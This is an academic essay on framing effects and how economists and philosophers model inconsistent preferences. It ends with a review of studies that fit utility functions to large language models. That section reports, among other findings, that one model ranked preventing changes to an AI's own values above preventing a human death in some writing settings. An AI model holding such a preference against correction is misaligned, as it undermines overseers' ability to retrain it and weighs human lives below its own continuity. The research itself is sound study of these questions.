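To test whether a framing effect is a mistake, one can show the person both descriptions, make sure there is nothing more to infer from either, and ask again. People who abandon one of their answers had overlooked something, like those who chose the worse pair of gambles in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. If people stand by both answers and can point to a difference that matters to them, such as pride in having resisted a drink, the original descriptions were incomplete. If they cannot rank the options, either choice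 may be acceptable. But if Carla sees both labels and still sells the pack for less than she paid, only because the trader is pointing at the other label, none of the defences applies to her.

This test, like Tversky and Kahneman's definition of invariance, relies on people's own judgement. Grüne-Yanoff asks whose judgement should count and under what conditions. He concludes that some framing effects are probably rational, but that nobody has found a generally accepted criterion for identifying them.

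Even so, the arguments help in judging particular cases. In the lung cancer study, a patient who knew nothing about the usual results of surgery could reasonably learn something from hearing about deaths instead of survivors. Physicians should have had much less to learn from the wording, but it changed their choices too, which looks more like an error.

The disease problem is harder to judge. When Sher and McKenzie asked people to describe its options for a committee, 81% of those who preferred the sure option described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. So the wording might work as a recommendation. But most people described the gamble in terms of both lives saved and deaths, which the original problem does not do, and Sher and McKenzie regard the results as preliminary. Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*,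 suggests that moral reasons, such as fairness and the difference between doing harm and allowing it, may justify the usual answers. This could be right if "400 people will die" made it sound as though the programme would kill them. But these reasons would not justify switching by someone who had compared the two versions and understood that the programmes were the same.

Even when a framing effect is clearly a mistake, it may not be clear which answer is wrong. People are more willing to wait for money when the choice is between "$5 today and $0 in a month" and "$0 today and $10 in a month" than when the zeros are left out. People could work out the zeros immediately, so anyone who switches must be wrong at least once. But extensionality requires only that the two answers agree, so a person could satisfy it by being patient both times or impatient both times.

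## Modelling an agent whose evaluations fail the tests

Carla, as before, rates the pack of meat 7 under the 95% fat-free label and 6 under the 5% fat label, with chicken at 6.5 and sausages at 4. Suppose she infers nothing else from the label and always chooses whatever she rates highest at the time:

| On offer | Choice with the 95% fat-free label | Choice with the 5% fat label |
|---|---|---|
| Pack and chicken | Pack | Chicken |
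| Pack and sausages | Pack | Pack |
| Chicken and sausages | Chicken | Chicken |
| All three | Pack | Chicken |

In the third row the pack has sold out, but its label is still on the shelf.

No single utility function can represent this reversal, so predicting what she will buy, or buying food for her, requires another kind of model.

We can compare models by counting the patterns of choice they allow. Carla has two possible choices from each pair and three from the full menu, which gives 24 patterns under each label and 576 (24 × 24) under both. A person with one strict ranking can produce only six of the 576, because there are six ways to rank three options. Carla's pattern is not one of the six. A model that allows more patterns can fit more people, but it predicts less about each of them.

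### Describing the outcomes more finely

One remedy is to treat the pack with each label as a separate outcome. We can then assign utilities of 4 to the pack labelled 95% fat-free, 3 to chicken, 2 to the pack labelled 5% fat and 1 to sausages, which reproduces every choice in the table. This model allows only 18 patterns, because chicken and sausages keep the same utilities under both labels. It also implies that if the shop put both packs side by side, Carla would pay extra for the one labelled 95% fat-free. That seems unlikely once she can see that they contain the same meat.

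If a prediction fails, the modeller can divide the outcomes again. Suppose Carla had chosen the pack over chicken, chicken over sausages, and sausages over the pack. We could distinguish "the pack when the alternative is chicken" from "the pack when the alternative is sausages", and do the same for the other two foods. Each of the six outcomes appears in only one choice, so we can assign 1 to those she picked and 0 to those she rejected. Because this method fits all 576 patterns, we can't use it to predict her next choice.

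John Broome's rule limits the method by treating two outcomes as the same if it would be irrational to prefer one to the other. The rule allows a distinction between bread when butter is available and bread when it isn't. In Salant and Rubinstein's example of a matchmaker choosing a husband for a particular woman, it also allows matching the same man with a different woman to count as a different outcome, so the woman is not just a frame. But if Carla has no reason to care about the label, the rule counts the two packs as one outcome and her reversal remains.

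Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, suggest drawing the line between outcomes and the conditions of choice by asking what would change if someone else made the choice. This doesn't require first deciding what is rational. A planner who has to give a person either a red car or a green car can ask which she would choose, because the colour is the same whoever chooses. But Carla's sister, who does her shopping, cannot buy "the pack that Carla chose while reading the 95% label". If the outcomes include the conditions under which Carla chooses, her sister cannot use Carla's choices as a guide. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will sometimes draw this line in different places.

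### Adding random error

People also contradict themselves when the frame stays the same, so Carla's reversal may be an accident. To find out, we need to observe her more than once. Suppose she chooses between the pack and chicken 40 times under each label, and picks the pack 32 times (80%) under the 95% label and 12 times (30%) under the 5% label. She also picks chicken over sausages 90% of the time under both labels.

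A random utility model adds a new random term to each option's fixed average utility v at every choice. If the random terms are equally likely to favour either option, Carla picks the pack more than half the time only if its average is higher. In a common version, the logit model, the probability that she picks the pack over chicken is

1 / (1 + exp(−(v(pack) − v(chicken)))).

A difference of 1.39 in favour of the pack gives an 80% probability of choosing it, and a difference of 0.85 in favour of chicken gives 30%. If the averages and the amount of noise are fixed, the probability must be the same under both labels, and the best single estimate is 55%, or 22 choices out of 40 under each label. The difference between 80% and 30% is about four and a half standard errors, so chance is a very poor explanation.

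A label might also change the amount of noise, for example by confusing Carla so that she chooses less carefully. Tripling the noise would reduce her chance of choosing the pack from 80% to 61%, but no amount of noise can take it below 50% while the pack has the higher average. So carelessness alone could explain a fall to 61% but not a fall to 30%, which means that the averages have changed.

This reasoning applies to one person's repeated choices. In a group, the majority can reverse even if nobody's averages change. Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B. With little noise, about 60% choose A. With enough noise, the people who slightly prefer A choose almost at random while the others still choose B, so the share choosing A falls towards 30%. Most framing experiments compare groups, so a reversed majority in those experiments is weaker evidence than one in Carla's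 repeated choices.

If we let the pack's average depend on the label, the logit model fits Carla's choices and makes new predictions. It predicts that she will pick the pack over sausages 97% of the time under the 95% label and 79% under the 5% label. With all three foods on offer, it predicts that she will pick the pack 78% of the time under the 95% label and 28% under the 5% label. These last figures assume that adding sausages does not change how often she picks the pack relative to chicken. The microwave study is a reason to doubt this, because adding a third oven changed which of the other two was more popular.

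If the averages are fixed and the random term consists of slips, the averages are a natural guide to what a person prefers. But the model cannot distinguish slips from changes in appetite, because both would produce the same choices. If the averages depend on the label, Carla has two sets of them, and the model provides no basis for choosing between them on her behalf.

### Making the frame part of the choice

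Salant and Rubinstein's choice function c(A, f) lets choice depend on the frame f as well as the options A. Without further assumptions, the function allows all 576 patterns. They also consider people who follow one ranking in each frame, as if the frame brought a particular consideration to mind. This restriction leaves 36 patterns, one for each pair of rankings. Carla fits it, ranking the pack first under the 95% label and chicken first under the 5% label. Her choices from pairs are enough to predict her choices from the full menu, but not her choices under a third label.

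Carla's choices could look like indifference to a researcher who did not know which label she had seen. She would sometimes pick the pack over chicken and sometimes the reverse, which fits a utility function that gives both foods 2 and sausages 1. Salant and Rubinstein warn against inferring indifference from such choices. A small price change can test the inference. Suppose chicken is worth $3.80 to Carla, while the pack is worth $4.00 or $3.60 depending on the label. If she were indifferent, taking ten cents off the chicken would make her choose it under either label, but she would still choose the pack under the 95% label.

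Sometimes even a ranking with ties does not fit an agent's choices. Salant and Rubinstein describe a person who picks the best available option in a good mood and the worst in a bad mood. He never picks the middle of three options, but he sometimes picks it when only one of the others is available. No single ranking can explain this, though anyone who knows his mood can predict every choice.

### Giving values to descriptions

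In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009) instead build the frame into the options. In their model, a person chooses between instructions of the form "if t then a, else b", where t is a statement about the world in the person's own language. In the lung cancer study, for example, t is a set of survival figures in one version and a set of death figures in the other. The model does not require the person to treat these as the same condition.

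The model also gives each person a "theory", the set of statements she takes for granted. If a patient's theory includes the statement that 90 live exactly when 10 die, and likewise for the other figures, the axioms require her to be indifferent between surgery on one condition and surgery on the other, so wording can no longer reverse her choice.

Blume and colleagues' main axiom is a form of cancellation. The simplest version compares two lists of the same options in different orders. If a person ranks every item on the first list except the last at least as high as the item beside it on the second, she must rank the last item on the second list at least as high as the last on the first. With the lists "pack, chicken, sausages" and "chicken, sausages, pack", this is just transitivity. Blume and colleagues prove that if a person's choices between instructions satisfy a stronger version,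 we can construct states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities that represent her as maximising expected utility. The states come from her descriptions, so they may include states the modeller considers impossible.

For example, we could represent Carla by supposing that she treats the two descriptions of the meat as separate facts:

| State, as Carla sees it | Probability | Utility of the pack |
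|---|---|---|
| 95% fat-free and 5% fat | 1/3 | 6.8 |
| 95% fat-free but not 5% fat | 1/3 | 7.2 |
| 5% fat but not 95% fat-free | 1/3 | 5.2 |

The 95% label rules out the last state, so the pack has an expected utility of (6.8 + 7.2) / 2 = 7. The 5% label rules out the middle state, so the expected utility is (6.8 + 5.2) / 2 = 6. Both match the ratings she gave. If she then accepts that the labels are equivalent, only the first state is left, so the pack has a utility of 6.8 under either label and she chooses it over chicken, which has a utility of 6.5.

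But the utilities 6.2, 7.8 and 5.8 would fit her ratings equally well, and with those she would choose chicken. The model therefore predicts that her reversal will disappear when she takes the equivalence into account, but not which food she will choose. If someone has to choose for her, the model suggests asking what she would choose after comparing the labels.

*Language-based Decisions* (2021) attributes framing effects of this kind to a mismatch between the modeller's view of the world and the agent's. *Sequential Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2023) extends the approach to plans with several steps. Its model includes a "selection function" that represents how a person interprets a vague description, such as an instruction to buy something lean.

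People may also accept that two descriptions are equivalent and still care which one is used, as Bermúdez believes Agamemnon does. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) discusses models in which utility depends directly on the language used to describe the outcomes. These models can represent Carla even if she keeps reversing her choice while she can see both labels. But they give no reason to expect the reversal to disappear, or to act on one of her evaluations rather than the other.

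### Keeping the rankings that hold in every frame

Bernheim and Rangel would have Carla's sister rely only on the choices that do not conflict. They write x P* y if a person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame. Carla never chooses sausages when either the pack or chicken is available, so P* ranks both above sausages. It does not rank the pack and chicken against each other.

P* can never form a cycle. Suppose x P* y, y P* z and z P* x, and a person has to choose from all three. She cannot choose y when x is available, z when y is available, or x when z is available. That leaves her nothing to choose, so at least one of the rankings must be false. But P* need not be transitive. Even if x P* y and y P* z, she might choose z from x and z alone, because y is not available.

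The result is an incomplete ranking, and a single utility function cannot represent it. A set of functions sometimes can, if one option ranks above another only when every function in the set agrees. For Carla, two functions are enough:

| | Pack | Chicken | Sausages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second function | 2 | 3 | 1 |

They agree only that sausages come last.

The same approach gives a range of money values. Carla would always choose the pack over any sum below $3.60 and any sum above $4.00 over the pack. Between those sums, her choice depends on the label. This 40-cent range is narrow enough to be useful. In the seabird survey, by contrast, the average answer was about seven times as high after the highest anchor as after the lowest. If one person's answers varied that much, P* would be very little help in judging the value of seabirds.

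Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to narrow the range by leaving out choices that people made while confused or manipulated, though they admit that these can be hard to identify. Suppose someone chooses cake over fruit at dinner, but had chosen fruit over cake the day before. One analyst might leave out the choice at dinner as a lapse of self-control. Another might leave out the earlier one, on the grounds that people can only appreciate cake properly when it is in front of them. The choices alone don't show which analyst is right. Bernheim and Rangel's method also lets the analyst keep both choices and accept that they give conflicting guidance.

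P* ranks one option above another only if the second is never chosen when both are available, which creates a practical problem. Carla took sausages over chicken in 10% of the repeated choices, so if we count every choice, P* no longer ranks chicken above sausages, even though she clearly prefers chicken. Bernheim and Rangel assume that a theory of behaviour has already established which options a person is willing to choose in each situation. An analyst with real data therefore has to separate slips from willing choices first, and a random utility model is one way to do so.

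Salant and Rubinstein raise a different problem with reading preferences from such a relation. A shopper might look at only the first few items on a shelf, sometimes just one, and buy the one she likes best. She will always choose A over B only if she likes A more and notices it first. The relation would be the same if her order of liking and her order of noticing were swapped, although only the order of liking reflects what she prefers. Salant and Rubinstein also think that inferring well-being from choice requires a strong assumption, because the two are independent in principle.

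P* is of little use for prediction because it can be computed for any of the 576 patterns. But it never contradicts a choice that a person makes consistently, so it is attractive to someone like Carla's sister, who wants to respect Carla's choices without claiming to know why she makes them.

### Stable values with changing weights

Another approach is to look for something stable beneath the changing choices. In *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, Mellers, Weber and colleagues (1995) studied how people's rankings of gambles and apartments depend on the kind of response they give. For gambles, the ranking of an entire large set changed with the kind of response. For apartments, the attribute that people judged more important affected their choices more than their ratings. The researchers could explain these results by supposing that people change their strategies, or the weights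 they give to attributes, while their underlying utilities stay the same.

To see how this could work, consider an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which people chose a snack to receive a week later. Those who were hungrier when they chose were more likely to pick something unhealthy but filling, although their present hunger had no obvious bearing on what they would want in a week. Suppose Milo values each snack for its energy and its healthiness:

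| | Energy | Healthiness | Total when hungry (weights 0.6 and 0.4) | Total when full (weights 0.4 and 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate bar | 8 | 2 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Apple | 3 | 7 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Banana | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The agent picks the chocolate bar over the apple when hungry and the apple when full, but each snack's energy and healthiness values stay the same. If we know those values for a banana too, and have worked out from his earlier choices how he weights energy and healthiness when hungry and when full, we can predict that he will choose the banana over either snack, hungry or not. A model with a separate ranking for each frame could not predict this, because it cannot rank a snack he has not chosen before.

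Mellers and colleagues show that a ranking can be unstable even when the values behind it are stable. Their result does not rule out other explanations, and a model that lets the weights change freely in every situation would again fit almost anything. Stable values also do not determine what is good for Milo, because we still have to decide which weights to use if there are no bananas.

### Looking for a true preference

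Many behavioural economists would say that one of Milo's choices is a mistake. On this view, people have true or "latent" preferences that do not depend on context, and psychological influences distort their choices. Hausman calls the process of recovering these preferences "preference purification". Thaler and Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. In one of their examples, a cafeteria director knows that customers tend to choose whatever she displays prominently. Thaler and Sunstein say she should arrange the food to make her customers better off "as judged by themselves".

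Purification would give Carla a complete ranking, which her sister could use to decide what to buy. But Carla's choices could mean either that she truly prefers the pack and the 5% label distorts her judgement, or that she truly prefers chicken and the 95% label distorts it. To decide between these accounts, the modeller needs evidence about which conditions produce errors.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that purification treats each person as if a perfectly rational agent lived inside an error-prone psychological shell. Their argument, which Sugden (2015) summarises in *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, is that nobody has explained how this inner agent would reason its way to a complete ranking. Even if correct reasoning forbids certain inconsistencies, it might not lead a person to any conclusion about whether the pack or chicken is better. In that case, a choice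 that depends on the label need not be an error, and removing all the errors might leave the dependence in place.

Sugden also argues that psychology has no use for latent preferences. Hunger directs Milo's attention towards energy, and attention is part of how people choose between options with several attributes, so psychologists can explain his choice without assuming he also has a true preference. To say that hunger distorts his choice, we would need to know how much attention he ought to pay to each attribute. Requiring equal attention doesn't settle this, because the result depends on how we count attributes. For example, if we count the effect of food on weight separately from its effect on health, equal attention favours the apple more.

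Sugden discusses a similar problem in an economic model of attention by Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer. An undistorted consumer in their model values a bottle of wine at its quality minus its price, giving equal weight to both. Suppose an Austrian wine costs $10 and a French wine costs $20, and the consumer thinks the French wine is 50% better. If he rates their quality 6 and 9 out of 10, he values the Austrian wine at −4 and the French wine at −11, so he prefers the Austrian. If he rates them 60 and 90 out of 100, the values are 50 and 70, so he prefers the French. Bordalo and colleagues write that they measure quality in dollars, which would avoid this dependence on the rating scale. But then the modeller must already know how many dollars the quality is worth to an undistorted consumer.

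The criticism is strong against anyone who assumes that a complete true ranking lies behind every reversal. It is weaker where the inconsistency disappears once people see the options clearly, as with Tversky and Kahneman's pairs of gambles. Carla's sister can reasonably buy chicken if Carla compares the labels and settles on it, but if Carla remains undecided, she has no true preference between the options for her sister to recover.

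Sugden lists Bernheim and Rangel among the economists who use or advocate purification, but they present P* as a way to respect choices directly, without reference to underlying objectives. Sugden's description fits them better when they exclude choices they consider confused. Sugden would replace the goal of satisfying preferences with that of giving people opportunities. A shop that stocked both the pack and chicken would then serve Carla well whichever she bought. This approach avoids having to rank the two, but it does not help her sister, who can bring home only one.

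### Total evaluations and constructed preferences

Whether Carla has any preference between the pack and chicken depends partly on what a preference is. Hausman argues that economists, whatever they may say, use the word to mean a total subjective comparative evaluation. The evaluation is comparative because it ranks one thing against another, subjective because it depends on how the person understands the options, and total because it includes everything that influences a choice except beliefs and the limits on what the person can choose. If Carla thinks eating chicken is wrong but likes the taste, both considerations help determine her preference.

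On this account, attitudes are among the inputs to preferences. Carla's liking for lean meat, her dislike of spending money and her concern for animals are each partial evaluations, and her preference is the ranking that results from all of them. Some psychological theories explain attitudes themselves in a similar way. Ledgerwood, Eastwick and Smith (2018) explain in *Toward an Integrative Framework for Studying Human Evaluation* that, on these theories, a person's attitude to an object depends on which attributes she thinks it has and how she evaluates each of them.

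Ledgerwood and colleagues also distinguish an attribute that people say they like from one that predicts their liking. For example, someone might say she likes bitter olive oil, but give lower ratings to the more bitter oils in a tasting. A modeller who wants to predict which oil she will enjoy should give more weight to the tasting.

Hausman thinks economists implicitly assume that preferences are stable and independent of context, but he regards both assumptions as idealisations and does not claim that people's total evaluations are consistent. Even a preference between one and two scoops of ice cream can depend on whether a person has just had a large dinner or is wearing an expensive suit. To make such a preference fully independent of context, we would have to rank complete states of the world, which nobody can do. A total evaluation can also rest on a whim, or collapse when the person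 thinks about it.

Carla therefore has a preference in Hausman's sense each time she shops, and it changes with the label. This weakens the contrast that Kahneman and colleagues draw between preferences and attitudes. Failing the tests shows that a person lacks the stable, context-free preferences of the standard model, but it does not show that she has only attitudes.

Others, such as Slovic, hold that people often construct their preferences when someone asks for them. This is compatible with Hausman's definition, since a person could construct a total evaluation on the spot, but it affects prediction. Suppose we want to predict Nadia's choice between two new candidates from her vote four years ago. Hausman points out that the old vote helps only if it is evidence of her preferences among the new candidates' policies and personalities. If she constructed her preference at the polling station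 from whatever came to mind, her vote may be poor evidence of those preferences. Hausman acknowledges that theories of construction could explain more about where preferences come from, but thinks they also destabilise the standard explanation of choice.

In *Judgementalism about normative decision theory*, Thoma (2019) proposes that a person's preferences track how desirable the options are in the light of all her relevant attitudes, even if she has never compared them. Thoma rejects the view that a preference is a judgement the person has made, though ideal deliberation could bring the person to the correct judgement. So Carla might prefer chicken without having noticed it, and an answer she made up in the shop could be wrong. The proposal therefore allows that people construct many of their answers, while holding that those answers can be right or wrong. But it faces a difficulty like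 the one Sugden raises for purification, because Carla's attitudes may not determine whether the pack or chicken is more desirable.

All these accounts have to separate preferences from beliefs. Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, describes two men who go to the same pizzeria. Vincent likes it best, but Tony prefers another one that he wrongly thinks is closed. A method based only on choices, including P*, would give the wrong preference for Tony unless the modeller knew what he believed.

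Guala concludes that preferences are dispositions to choose that depend on beliefs, and that different mechanisms can produce them. He compares "preference" to "force" in physics, which covers both gravity and electromagnetism. A committee can have preferences in this sense and can fail the tests for different reasons than Carla does. Suppose one member ranks three plans A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Majority voting then puts A above B, B above C, and C above A, although every member has a consistent ranking. Hausman has accepted Guala's point that such agents can have preferences. He has also accepted that his own account, which treats preferences as states of mind, describes only human preferences.

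## Fitting utility functions to language models

On Guala's account, a computer program could have preferences. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to reply to written prompts, are convenient to test because a researcher can ask a model the same question thousands of times without any answer affecting the next.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted utility functions to 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Each prompt presented two outcomes and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. The method has three steps:

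1. Ask about a pair 20 times, ten times in each order, and count how often the model picks each outcome. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so an algorithm selects about 9,000 informative ones.
2. Fit a random utility model to the counts.
3. Use the fitted utilities to predict the model's choices on pairs left out of the fit.

Unlike the logit model of Carla's choices, the random utility model here gives each outcome x its own variance σ²(x) as well as an average utility μ(x). The probability that the language model picks x over y is

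Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time.

For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the fitted utilities predicted the more frequent choice in 92.0% of held-out pairs, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Mazeika and colleagues also report that the largest models chose in cycles in fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three options, compared with the quarter expected from coin flips. Both measures improved as models became more capable.

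They conclude that large models have coherent value systems, and that these guide what the models do. They offer three further kinds of evidence:

- The utility of a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100, came closer to the average utility of its prizes in more capable models.
- When the question was open-ended, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.
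- A simple statistical model could predict the fitted utilities from the internal activity of the larger language models, but hardly at all from that of the smallest.

The third result suggests that the utilities do more than redescribe the choices, but a model that had only learned how people usually evaluate parrots and property rights might contain the same information.

### Orders, wordings and rates of exchange

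Models sometimes pick "A" whichever outcome it stands for. In Mazeika and colleagues' example, GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but chose the same outcome in either order when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. They interpret always answering "A" as indifference, and count it as a 50–50 split by averaging over the two orders. This averaging improved the prediction of held-out choices in many models.

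Indifference may not be quite the right word. Changing the price can test for it, as with Carla's pack and chicken. If GPT-4o also answered "A" whenever the sum was $4,000, the value it put on the car would seem more like the vague value of Sher and McKenzie's mug.

Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether the utilities of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini stayed similar when the prompts changed superficially. They translated the questions and outcomes into six other languages, altered capitals, punctuation and spacing, added typos, rephrased the question, and replaced the labels A and B with others such as Red and Blue. They also placed the question after long, unrelated material about software. The utilities correlated highly across all these versions.

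These tests vary how things are described, but only fairly mildly. Apart from the translations, they mostly change the rest of the question rather than the descriptions of the outcomes. None of them describes the same outcome first by the number of survivors and then by the number of deaths, as the disease problem used with human subjects does.

The claims that caused the most widespread alarm concern exchange rates between goods. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about different quantities of a good, such as lives saved in one country, and fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the quantity. On this curve, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100, which resembles people's weak response to the number of birds. The researchers then calculated how much of one good has the same utility as a given amount of another, and concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly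 ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Such rates are sensitive to small changes in the utilities. Suppose the curves for two countries have the same slope, a = 0.5, but the intercept b is 1.15 higher for the second country. One life in the second country is then worth exp(1.15 / 0.5), or about ten, lives in the first. If b were only 0.80 higher, the rate would be about five.

### What held-out accuracy shows

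High accuracy on held-out pairs is good evidence that a model's preferences form an order. Each outcome is compared with many alternatives, so the utility function could not fit well if an outcome's value depended heavily on the alternative. The models pass this test of context dependence, but only for pairs. The experiment did not test whether a third option would act as a decoy, as the expensive microwave did.

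The order may also be coarse. A model could sort the 500 outcomes into five tiers of 100, always pick from the higher tier, and choose at random within a tier. About 80% of pairs would combine different tiers, and the fit would predict those correctly. It would get about half of the others right by chance, for an overall accuracy of about 90%. A result like GPT-4o's therefore does not guarantee that a model reliably ranks outcomes of similar value, such as saving a life in one country and saving a life in another.

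The choices also all come from asking in one way. A utility function can fit Carla's choices perfectly if she only ever sees the 95% fat-free label. Testing whether the same function fits her choices under another label requires showing her that label.

### Changing the task

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had models make each choice as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. A fifth, neutral prompt contained only the question. In every setting, the model could write a few hundred words of reasoning before it answered.

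Five models each chose between the outcomes in every possible pair from a list of 50, making 122,500 choices per model. A companion experiment on attitudes to countries brought the total to more than 1.2 million choices.

A model's rankings were broadly similar across settings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between two settings. But an outcome moved by an average of 2.5 places between settings, and 61% of outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two settings. World events, which included nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease, moved least (1.4 places), while outcomes involving animals and human lives moved about three places.

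Some of these changes matter a good deal. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values or design above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other three settings. An evaluator who used only the neutral prompt would have missed these rankings.

To study rates of exchange, Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided the utility of one outcome by that of another. They did this in all five settings and compared each pair's largest ratio with its smallest. For the median pair, the largest was 2.47 times the smallest. When they measured the value of human lives against a large sum of money, the ratio varied by a factor of 1.89.

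The figure of 2.47 exaggerates the differences between settings because it compares the largest and smallest of five estimates. If the true ratio never changed and each estimate had a typical error of 20%, the largest would still be about 1.6 times the smallest. Comparing the settings in pairs gives an average factor of 1.55. These ratios also measure something different from Mazeika and colleagues' rates, which compare quantities of goods with equal utility. So the result shows that the spacing of the utilities is unstable, but we cannot infer from it how much the rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life would change.

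Noise alone probably doesn't explain the effect of the task. For Llama 3.3 70B, the one model tested this way in the experiment on countries, changing the task produced significant differences in 22 of 60 comparisons, against 3 of 30 for paraphrases and 8 of 150 for changes in the randomness setting. All five models also shifted in the same direction, ranking richer countries relatively higher under the neutral prompt and poorer ones relatively higher in the video script. The neutral prompt is therefore also a frame that affects the rankings.

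It is less clear that the models' preferences changed. A ghostwriter may reach one verdict in a newspaper column and another in a Reddit post because she is judging what suits each piece. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a change in a model's preferences from a change in its estimate of what the user expects. The distinction may not matter much for predicting what the model will write, but it matters more for the claim that the model applies one set of values to every task.

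For related evidence from outside writing tasks, Trhlik and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, which found that choices between pairs of options shifted substantially depending on who asked and how. That test covered one family of models and a narrow set of questions about the model's welfare.

### Asking for dollars

Developers also use language models to estimate what a particular person wants. A travel program might read a customer's description of her tastes, ask a model what she would pay for various flights, and book the best one. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such answers fit a single utility function. The answers are the model's judgements about the customer, so they do not measure the model's own values.

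Ford and colleagues asked six models the most a customer would pay for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it exactly as attractive as another. If the customer's utility is the value of the item minus its price, the two kinds of answer have to agree.

For example, suppose a model answers that Omar would pay up to $400 for a morning flight and $300 for an evening one. The morning flight costs $350 and the evening flight $200, so he would gain $50 from the first and $100 from the second. The price of the evening flight would therefore have to rise by $50 to make him indifferent. If the model instead answers that the price would have to fall by $20, that answer implies that Omar prefers the morning flight, while its earlier answers imply that he prefers the evening one.

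The researchers asked each model 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotels, asking each question 15 times. They then looked for the set of item values that best reproduced the average answers. For five of the six models, no set of values fitted the answers in any of the nine groups of questions, and for the sixth, none fitted in four of the groups. The typical error was 2 to 6% of the listed price for flights and apartments, but 19 to 45% for hotels.

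Depending on the model, between 42% and 88% of direct comparisons differed significantly from the figure implied by the two separate prices. Clear reversals, like Omar's, were rarer, at 2% to 13%. So each model's answers were mostly consistent about which offer was better, but often inconsistent about how much better. Similarly, survey respondents' dollar answers are a better guide to how they rank public goods than to how much they value them.

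Ford and colleagues assume that an extra dollar is worth the same to the customer however much he has spent. This should be roughly true for most people buying a $300 flight, though it might not be for someone on a tight budget. People also fail procedure invariance, but the researchers had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, so we don't know whether the models are worse.

### Repeating a question

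Asking a model the same question 20 times draws 20 answers from one distribution. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same between calls, and in these experiments each call starts without a record of the earlier answers. In Krueger and Schkade's terms, the true stability s is therefore 1 by construction, and any disagreement between answers is noise. This means that repeating the question doesn't measure stability over time, which psychologists study with retests.

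Researchers can control how much noise there is in a model's answers by setting its temperature, which determines how often the model departs from its most likely reply. At a temperature of zero, a model would give the same answer almost every time, but this would not mean that its values were firmer. Mazeika and colleagues found that the average utilities of two models barely changed with temperature (correlations above 0.99), so the randomness in the answers does not seem to distort the ranking.

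Repeating a question helps separate noise from a lasting inconsistency. Ford and colleagues write each answer as the figure that the best-fitting utility function predicts, plus a persistent discrepancy for that question, plus a random error. Averaging over more calls shrinks the random error but does not change the discrepancy. With a thousand more answers about Omar's flights, we could measure the disagreement between the two kinds of question more precisely, but the disagreement would remain.

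The closest thing to the passing of time for a model is a long conversation or a new round of training. Mazeika and colleagues tested the effect of a long conversation by showing the model more and more software material before asking about its preferences, and the utilities of seven outcomes hardly changed. Conversations about the outcomes themselves might have more effect.

Training can quickly change how a model ranks outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. A utility function fitted to one version of a model may therefore predict the next version's choices poorly. However, Mazeika and colleagues also found that capable models had similar utilities, perhaps because developers train them on similar text.

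### From choices to behaviour

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tried to use the preferences of seven models as incentives for good work. They first fitted utilities for four kinds of outcome. Three were lives saved, grouped by religion, by nationality and by animal species, and the fourth was public policies. The 28 fits predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889.

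Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations from Chinese and reports on technical failures. The prompt described the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other models judged the pairs of texts without seeing the promised outcomes.

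To check that the quality of the work could vary at all, Zhou and Ackerman also tried other changes to the prompt:

| Change to the prompt | Compared with | Share of decided comparisons won | Model-task combinations with a clear improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome as the prize | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Urging the model to make an effort | No such urging | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
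| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
| Harmful cause as the prize | No prize | 40.5% | not applicable |

The margin of error for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any effect of the preferred outcome was small. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model.

That seems right, but the experiment does not show that the rankings have no effect on behavior. A conscientious translator might do equally good work for a dolphin charity and a toad charity while caring much more about dolphins. The last row shows that the promised outcome can affect a model's work, at least when that outcome is harmful. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and removed outright refusals before comparing the texts.

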